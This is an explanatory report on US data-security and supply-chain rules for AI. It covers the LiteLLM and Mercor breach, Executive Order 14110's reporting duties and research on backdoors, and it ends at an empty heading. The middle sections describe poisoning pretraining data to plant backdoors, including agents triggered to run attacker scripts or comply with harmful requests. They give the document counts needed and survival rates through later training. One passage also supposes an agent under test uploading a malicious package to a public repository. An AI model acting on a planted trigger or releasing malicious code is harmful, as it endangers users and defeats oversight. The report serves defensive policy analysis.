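# Data-security and supply-chain security requirements for AI systems in US policy

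## What is the AI supply chain, and what does it mean to secure it?

The AI supply chain consists of the chips, data, model weights, software, hosting and updates that an AI system depends on, and the people and organisations that supply them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Almost no organisation makes all of these things itself. A company selling an AI product typically rents its computers, downloads most of its software and starts from a model that someone else trained. Any of those suppliers can make a mistake, suffer a break-in, act in bad faith or stop supplying. US rules for securing the AI supply chain are spread across statutes, presidential orders, purchasing contracts and company promises, which bind different people.

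Suppose a federal agency buys an assistant that answers its staff's questions from its case files. The contractor that built the assistant downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights are publicly available), fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on examples of the job), and now runs it on a commercial cloud. When a caseworker types a question, a search program finds the relevant passages in the files and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. The agency signed only one contract, but it depends on many suppliers, including the model's developer and the cloud provider.

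### The layers

In June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to national security agencies. Section 6(d) defines the "AI technology stack" as hardware and related infrastructure, data pipelines and labelling systems, models and systems, security measures for those models and systems, and applications for particular uses. The definition applies only for the memorandum's purposes, so a benefits office buying an assistant need not use it, but it is a useful guide to the layers of the supply chain. Judging by the summary in the National Association of Manufacturers' *President Trump Seeks to Export "American AI Technology Stack"*, an earlier order on AI exports had nearly the same list. That origin may explain why the list has no separate entry for software libraries or updates, which exporters seldom sell on their own.

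Hardware here means chips, servers, storage, networking and accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Most of its risks are familiar from ordinary computing, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with other governments' agencies. However, accelerators add their own drivers and firmware, which attackers can target. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) dates the current version of the guide to March 2026 and lists the US National Security Agency (NSA) among its co-sealing agencies. The White House counts cloud services as infrastructure, whereas the joint guide also treats them as third-party services. Treating them as third-party services suits the agency better, because a cloud provider is a company with its own staff, subcontractors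 and other customers.

Training data shapes the model's weights. Labelling means attaching correct answers or preferences to that data, often by hand. The assistant also reads data while it runs, namely the case files, which the contractor has split into passages and indexed for search. Someone can alter that index at any time without changing the model.

Weights differ from the rest of the chain because nobody can tell what they do by reading them. An engineer can work out what a script does from its code, but has to run a model to see how it behaves. An outsider also can't check the weights by repeating the training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that differences in chip scheduling and rounding build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A hash, a short fingerprint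 computed from a file, can prove that the contractor's copy matches the published one, but not how the publisher made it.

The AI supply chain also includes the ordinary software around the model. Cesarano and Monperrus built a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use and traced their dependencies. The projects directly name 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those depend on brings the total to 11,508, and the whole system to roughly 392 million lines of code. The operator gets nearly four lines of code it did not choose for each line it did. A modest assistant would need fewer than 48 projects and therefore less code, but there is no obvious reason why the share of unchosen code would be much smaller.

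All of these parts change after delivery, and the failures that result are often hard to notice. If the contractor updates the program that turns text into searchable numbers but forgets to rebuild the index, the assistant finds worse passages without raising an error. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, the customer may not know when the model changes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a widely quoted test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no changelog and no older version to go back to.

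For the agency's assistant, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Component | Who supplies it | What the agency cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Hardware makers, through the cloud company | The firmware, and who handled the machines before installation |
| Hosting | The cloud company | Which of its staff and subcontractors can reach the system |
| Base model weights | The developer that published them, usually through a download site | The training data, and whether anyone tampered with it |
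| Fine-tuning data and labels | The contractor, perhaps with a labelling firm | Who wrote the examples, and who checked them |
| Software libraries | Thousands of outside maintainers | Most of the packages, which come in as dependencies of other packages |
| Case files and search index | The agency supplies the files, the contractor builds the index | Where copies and logs of the files end up |
| Updates | All of the above | When a part changed, and whether anyone tested the whole again |

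NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from US and allied agencies, advises anyone adopting another party's model to seek a formal certification that the provider knows of no compromised data in its training set, and to be cautious without one. This works when there is a seller to ask, but the contractor here downloaded the base model from a link, and its publisher may owe neither the contractor nor the agency an answer.

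### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code defines information security as protection that provides integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on access and disclosure, and availability means timely and reliable access. In section 6(c) of NSPM-11, "AI security" means protecting the whole technology stack, from design through deployment, to ensure the same three properties.

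Theft of a model's weights is the clearest failure of confidentiality. The thief gets the product of an expensive training run, can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keeps it, since nobody can recall a copy. Foreign theft was one of the concerns behind NSPM-11, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The contractor's base model doesn't raise this concern because its weights are already public, but the fine-tuned version might. If the contractor trained it on real case files, an attacker with access to it could try to extract fragments of those files, a technique that NCSC-NZ lists as training data extraction.

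An integrity failure can begin long before the agency buys anything. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. NSA and its partners reason that models take their decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic, and the damage can carry over to any other model built on the first. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an assistant with a backdoor might work properly for months and then misreport every file that mentions a particular name. Researchers have planted backdoors in experiments.

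Availability can fail without an attacker, because a supplier may withdraw its service. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The downloaded model is an advantage here, since its publisher cannot switch off a copy in the contractor's storage. But the cloud company can still close the account, and the contractor, which employs the only people who understand the system, can go out of business.

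### Data security and supply-chain security

Data security means protecting data from unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction, according to the intelligence community's definition, which NSA and its partners adopt. Supply-chain security is about whether to trust a system's components and their suppliers. An agency can do well at one and badly at the other. It might encrypt every case file and log every access, then feed the files to a model with a backdoor. Or it might vet every component but leave the files in a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open.

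Data security and supply-chain security overlap because data is itself a component of AI systems. NSA and its partners call the data used to develop, test and operate an AI system a critical part of the AI supply chain, so a poisoned dataset is a failure of both. A supply-chain compromise can also lead to a data breach, as happened in spring 2026 at Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and that developers download millions of times a day. The code, which harvested login credentials, was found and removed within hours, but Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. A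 second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.

It is unclear how much Mercor's customers lost. Reports that the thieves took datasets belonging to the AI companies were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote, as was how Lapsus$ obtained the data. The data breach came after a library was tampered with, which is a supply-chain problem, and Mercor's own product is part of other companies' supply chains. A rule that covered only data storage would not have covered the library.

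### Whom the rules bind

A statute binds whomever Congress names in it. A regulation comes from an agency using power delegated by Congress, and it can bind the public as a statute does. The agency must normally publish a draft first and take comments, typically for at least 30 days, though the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* notes exemptions for guidance and for matters relating to contracts. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, usually reaches private parties only indirectly, and lasts until a later president revokes it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11 differs from an order mainly in form. A binding operational directive is narrower, defined in the U.S. Code as a compulsory direction to an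 agency for the purpose of protecting federal information and systems. A contract clause binds the company that signs the contract, and binds that company's suppliers only if the company writes the same terms into its contracts with them. A voluntary commitment, such as the Accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, depends on the signatory choosing to keep it.

Guidance is not binding. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the joint data-security guide and "encouraged" agencies and critical infrastructure operators to review it.

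For the assistant, this leaves the duties unevenly spread. Section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to protect the systems that contractors operate for them as well as their own, so the agency remains responsible even when a contractor does the work. The contractor's duties depend largely on its contract. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest terms such as audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on using the customer's data for training. The cloud company's duties depend on its own agreements. The developer that published the base model has no agreement with the agency, and neither do most maintainers of the software libraries.

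Four federal bodies do most of the work of writing and applying these rules:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's own office, oversees the information security policies of federal agencies.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards and guidelines that those policies draw on.
- CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, helps agencies carry out the policies and issues the department's binding directives to them.
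- NSA, in the Department of Defense, is responsible for the security of national security systems, and its AI Security Center (NSA, 2025) publishes guidance on protecting AI.

National security systems are those that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, command of military forces, weapons or classified information, along with others critical to military or intelligence missions. Homeland Security's directives and most of OMB's powers under section 3553 do not apply to them. The same AI assistant would therefore fall under different authorities at a benefits office and at an intelligence agency.

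NIST's position on AI has become less settled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. About two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking public comment on a draft document. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. The centre is therefore still drafting guidance, but it may not be doing so independently.

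## How strong is the evidence that AI supply chains can be attacked?

Attackers have already used AI software packages, model files and agent add-ons to run malicious code on other people's machines. The evidence on data poisoning comes from laboratories, where researchers have planted backdoors in models they trained themselves. Some of those backdoors survived all later training, but the main studies did not involve poisoning a commercial model through the open web.

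### Poisoned training data

Developers pretrain language models (the first and largest round of training) mostly on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence a model. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes from that work: buying lapsed web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, and editing Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a recent open training set, and experiments generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

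*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including variations and repeat runs. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

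The standard models were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows why a fixed count matters by comparing that total with what an attacker would need if success required poisoning 0.1% of the training data.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
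|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (a hypothetical larger model) | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, a larger training set doesn't make the attacker's work harder, and a larger crawl offers more places to put the documents. Filters also help less, because an attacker who expects a filter to remove 90% of the poisoned documents can plant 2,500 instead of 250.

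Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This matters for the agency's assistant because outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate one. Souly and colleagues add that how feasible this is in practice is less well studied.

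Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make models write bad code or bypass safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to send out private information. The number of documents needed may also be only roughly constant. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison varied with model size and with how far training had progressed.

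An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted web comment would get in. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker a 0.13% chance of success on a randomly chosen page, so getting 250 poisoned documents in would take roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them.

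Graf and colleagues ran no live attack and used the filters of one public dataset. Commercial developers may filter differently, and some also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison that Souly and colleagues had used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Gibberish poisoning, the attack with the best evidence, may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

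### Do backdoors survive later training?

Commercial models go through several more rounds of training after pretraining, so poisoned pretraining data is useful to an attacker only if its effects survive those rounds. Souly and colleagues didn't test this under realistic conditions, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Anthropic researchers, did so in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

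Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. When a prompt contained a trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also scored as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests, so a buyer who ran ordinary benchmarks would not have detected the poisoning.

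However, 0.1% was about half a million documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with a rarer trigger, which had worked on only 20% of prompts at the full dose. They didn't test small doses with the stronger trigger, the experiment that would matter most for judging the risk.

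Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor better, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models generally kept a smaller fraction of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over its rival, without using a trigger. A poisoning rate of 0.1% shifted the largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Perhaps clean fine-tuning changes a model's general preferences but leaves a triggered behaviour intact because the trigger never appears during fine-tuning. Neither study tested that explanation.

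Results also conflict for backdoors that attackers plant after pretraining. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor for writing vulnerable code stayed active through safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of preference training (training on which of two answers is better) switched off a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker's skill may explain much of the disagreement. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple backdoors faded with further training, while one designed to last kept over 99% of its effect. If so, the average published result is a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do.

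### Malicious files and packages

Loading a model file can compromise a computer even if the model itself has no backdoor. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that files in the common pickle format can carry code that runs when someone loads them. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models with such malicious code on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Such sites now scan uploads and promote formats that cannot execute code. The count is nearly three years old and is a poor guide to how common malicious files are today.

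Agents depend on a newer kind of component called skills, which are downloadable add-ons that let an agent do a particular job. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) collects several counts of malicious skills from early 2026. The firm Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) then on the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, were malicious. All but six came from one campaign, which put credential-stealing software on developers' machines. A broader scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. The first rate is about 75 times the second, probably because Koi looked at a single marketplace during an attack. Neither rate is a sensible estimate for agent skills in general.

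The compromise of LiteLLM, the library behind the Mercor breach, began when attackers broke into Trivy, a widely used security scanner, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this exposed a token, a credential for publishing on PyPI, the public repository from which developers download Python packages. On 24 March 2026 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both would have passed a check that looked only at the publishing account.

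The malicious code collected cloud credentials, server login keys, and secrets from systems that manage large groups of machines. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads and credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with the discovery. The number of victims is harder to know, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. According to Trend Micro, a bug made the malware start new processes in an endless loop until the machine crashed. This exposed the attack, which might otherwise have gone undetected for much longer.

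In an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a library for image-recognition models, the attackers compromised the project's automated build process and then its publishing token. PyPI, the repository where the library is published, found that the attackers had not exploited a security flaw in PyPI itself.

An AI agent could also release a malicious package without anyone intending it to target the public. If a developer tested an agent's hacking skills and mistakenly left the test system connected to the internet, the agent might upload such a package to a real repository, so isolating test systems is a sensible precaution.

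### The limits of detection

Nobody knows how common poisoning is in deployed models. Souly, Hu, Graf and their colleagues all studied poison they had planted themselves, and none of them describes a commercial model that an outsider had poisoned. Measuring how common it is would require access to developers' training data or a reliable test for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Harmful material can go unnoticed in a large dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that developers had already used to train popular image generators. Those instances were about 0.00002% of the samples, a smaller share than the 250 poisoned documents made up in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

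Tests for backdoors exist, but each depends on an assumption that a buyer may not be able to check. In February, Microsoft (2026) released research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on models memorising poisoned training examples, which it extracts and tests as possible triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied this method to a backdoor they had built and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their alternative trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked suspicious prompts much better than chance for every backdoor they report. But they had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A buyer whose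 collection lacks such prompts could miss the backdoor.

False alarms are also a problem. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor its developers tried, but in one test it flagged two of six clean models because the developers had trained those two with smaller learning steps. A correction fixed this, but the alarm threshold for one family of models is based on a single clean example. Suppliers use many training recipes and don't always publish them, so error rates measured in one laboratory may not apply to models from elsewhere.

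*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko 2026) proves that a defender can, in principle, recover any trigger rule that an attacker plants through poisoned labels. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples has learned the rule, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and full access to a model doesn't supply them. The proof also doesn't cover rules that someone writes directly into the weights. The result is likely to help investigators after an incident more than buyers before one.

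Nathanson and colleagues treat automated backdoor probes as a way to decide which models need a closer look, not as certification. That seems right, because no current test can establish that a model is "free of backdoors," so a supplier could not prove that it had met a contract requiring this.

### Are ordinary flaws and stolen passwords the bigger problem?

A sceptic could argue that exotic attacks on AI distract from ordinary software flaws and stolen passwords, which do more harm. The incidents so far mostly support this view. The attackers behind the LiteLLM and Ultralytics compromises used stolen publishing tokens, and the OpenClaw campaign spread a conventional credential stealer. OpenClaw also had an ordinary flaw, fixed in January 2026, that let an attacker take over a user's agent after a single click on a link. None of this required poisoning a model. Carelessness also seems far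 more common than malice. A scan of 42,447 agent skills that Bhardwaj cites found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, while another scan confirmed 0.16% as malicious.

The delay and risk of failure involved in poisoning also support the sceptic's view. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to crawl them, filter them, train a model and release it, with a good chance of failure at each step. A stolen token can yield working credentials the same day, and perhaps a route to a developer's unreleased model weights. A criminal who wants money therefore has little reason to choose poisoning, though a government that wants a hidden weakness in a rival's systems might be more willing to wait.

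The sceptic's case is weaker as an argument against supply-chain rules. The organisations that installed the malicious LiteLLM had not lost a password beforehand, so better password habits on their part would not have stopped the installation. They trusted a library whose maintainers had trusted a security scanner. The attackers got in with stolen credentials, but one exposed token led to more than 40,000 downloads through the supply chain.

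The record of known incidents is also biased towards attacks that people notice. The malware in LiteLLM, for example, crashed machines. A well-made backdoor gives no such sign, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no backdoors exist. Backdoors become more dangerous as agents replace chatbots, because an attacker can use a backdoor in an agent to run commands.

It makes sense to spend first on protecting accounts, build systems and package updates, where losses are already happening. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and giving the agent only the access its job requires. These measures would restrain both malicious skills and poisoned models, even if nobody had found the backdoor. They would do little if a backdoor made the agency's assistant misreport certain case files, because the assistant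 would be writing a wrong answer rather than running a command that could be blocked.

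## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what was left after its repeal?

The Biden administration started with eight voluntary commitments on AI, which seven companies made in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

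### What the companies promised about model weights

In the third commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to limit access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" to staff whose jobs required it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The text doesn't define that environment or provide for outside inspection. The insider-threat programme should match the protections for the company's most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak protections for those secrets could meet this part of the commitment with equally weak protections for its weights.

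The commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so they did not cover GPT-4's weights. They did not address the origin of training data or outside software. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* called them a possible step forward but questioned how forceful voluntary commitments would be.

### What developers had to report

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied its reporting duties to "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include automating cyberattacks and helping non-experts make biological weapons.

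Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, to report on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, including physical and cyber protections for the integrity of the training process
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response

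Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 required developers to report their security measures but set no minimum level of protection. A developer that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could have complied by accurately reporting how the server was protected. The reporting requirements also had no separate item for security incidents, although a theft of weights would presumably have changed what a developer had to report about who possessed them.

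### The computing thresholds

The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which is hard to know before training. The order therefore set provisional thresholds based on computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, and required Commerce to update them. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys of defence industries, proposed revised thresholds in a draft rule on reporting by AI developers.

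| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Commerce's proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same, with a multiplication and addition counted as two operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10²⁰, with links above 300 gigabits per second and no mention of a single data centre |

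A standard rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and training needs about twice as much again to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, on 20 trillion tokens:

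6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The run exceeds the threshold by a fifth, so the developer must report it. If the developer counted each paired multiplication and addition as one operation, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵, and the run wouldn't have to be reported. The order didn't say which method to use, so Commerce's note on counting could determine whether a developer had to report a run. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need about 14 days for this run at its theoretical maximum speed, or 35 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

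The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. By the same formula, it took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. A contractor fine-tuning a downloaded model for a federal agency would normally be far below the threshold too. In 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." The thresholds were meant to identify unusually capable models, and reports based on them would have given the government little information about the supply chains of the AI that agencies were buying.

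Computing power is at best a rough proxy for capability, since better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a January 2025 export rule still used a similar threshold to restrict exports of model weights. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026, instead uses a classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

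### Checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign developer can rent chips from an American cloud company instead of importing them. Section 4.2(c) of the order required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have had to bar foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers passed on the same information.

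Section 4.2(d) added identity checks for foreign customers who bought through resellers. The resellers would have kept records of customers' names, addresses, payment methods, contact details and IP addresses. Commerce could exempt particular resellers or types of account, for example if they followed good security practice.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, providers had to report a training run only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre that met the order's capacity and networking thresholds. A customer who could split the work between smaller sites would have avoided the second condition. Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have finalised it. These checks would have helped the government see who was training powerful models on American machines, but would not have made an American buyer's model any safer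 from tampering.

### How could an order bind private companies?

The order used two statutes to impose requirements on private companies. The cloud provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under a national emergency that earlier presidents had declared and extended over foreign cyberattacks. The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over domestic industry for national defence.

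The order didn't say which part of the Defense Production Act it was using. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) inferred from the order's wording that it was section 705, and Commerce's proposed rule later confirmed this. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. A 2012 order had delegated that power to Commerce. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. An analysis on Lawfare distinguishes this power to gather information from the Act's stronger power to compel companies to accept and prioritise government contracts.

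Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. Chilson (2024), in testimony to a House committee, called section 4.2 a misuse of the Act. At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what handing over test results had to do with defence production. The member added that the country was not at war and that AI would not go away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset." Twenty state attorneys general objected that the reporting requirements lacked legal authority.

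Bullock and colleagues thought the main objections were weak. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. They also argued that safety testing is part of making a product, and cited as precedent the Bureau of Industry and Security's use of section 705 in 2018 to survey suppliers of the C-17 military transport aircraft. More than ten pages of the Bureau's report covered the suppliers' spending on physical and cyber security.

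That precedent is good support for asking developers how they protect their weights, but weaker support for asking them every quarter indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that past surveys had been snapshots of an industry, and that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime. The statute's broad wording probably still favours the government. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation removed the duty that a court would have examined.

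Even if the government was right, section 705 only let it collect information. Requiring developers to encrypt their weights or vet their data suppliers would need another legal basis. A second Lawfare analysis, from 2026, considered whether existing law would let a president make companies submit models for vetting. It shortlisted three statutes and quickly dismissed two, leaving the Defense Production Act to examine.

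### What the order left to guidance

The order dealt with training data and third-party components mainly through guidance that developers did not have to follow. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe and secure AI. These had to include a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework (a set of recommended practices for building software) covering generative AI and dual-use models.

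Section 4.2 touched on data poisoning by requiring developers to describe how they protected the integrity of training. But it didn't require them to list their datasets, data-labelling firms or software libraries. A developer could have answered every item without mentioning a library such as LiteLLM, which attackers compromised in 2026. Biden addressed software suppliers' security attestations in separate orders, such as Executive Order 14144.

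The order set out how security guidance for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, could become binding. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI risk framework into security guidelines for operators. White House officials then had another 240 days to coordinate steps towards making those guidelines mandatory, in whole or part. Together these deadlines ran to 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office. Agencies would still have needed their own legal powers to regulate each industry, so binding rules were always unlikely to be in place by then.

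### The reporting rule

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent to companies on 26 January 2024. Its proposed rule would have replaced this one-off survey with quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security of any above-threshold training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would also have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report.

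In its proposal, Commerce made a better case than the order did for why defence officials needed to know about model security. It made the supply-chain argument that the government could not rely on a model in military equipment without knowing how well its developer had protected it from hostile actors who might disable or manipulate it. Commerce estimated that responding would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and promised to keep the answers confidential. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked Commerce to abandon the rule because it said the rule would burden developers and threaten their proprietary information.

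The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, leaving the administration little more than three months to finish the rule. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. It is unclear whether it ever formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule isn't legally binding in either case.

### What survived the revocation?

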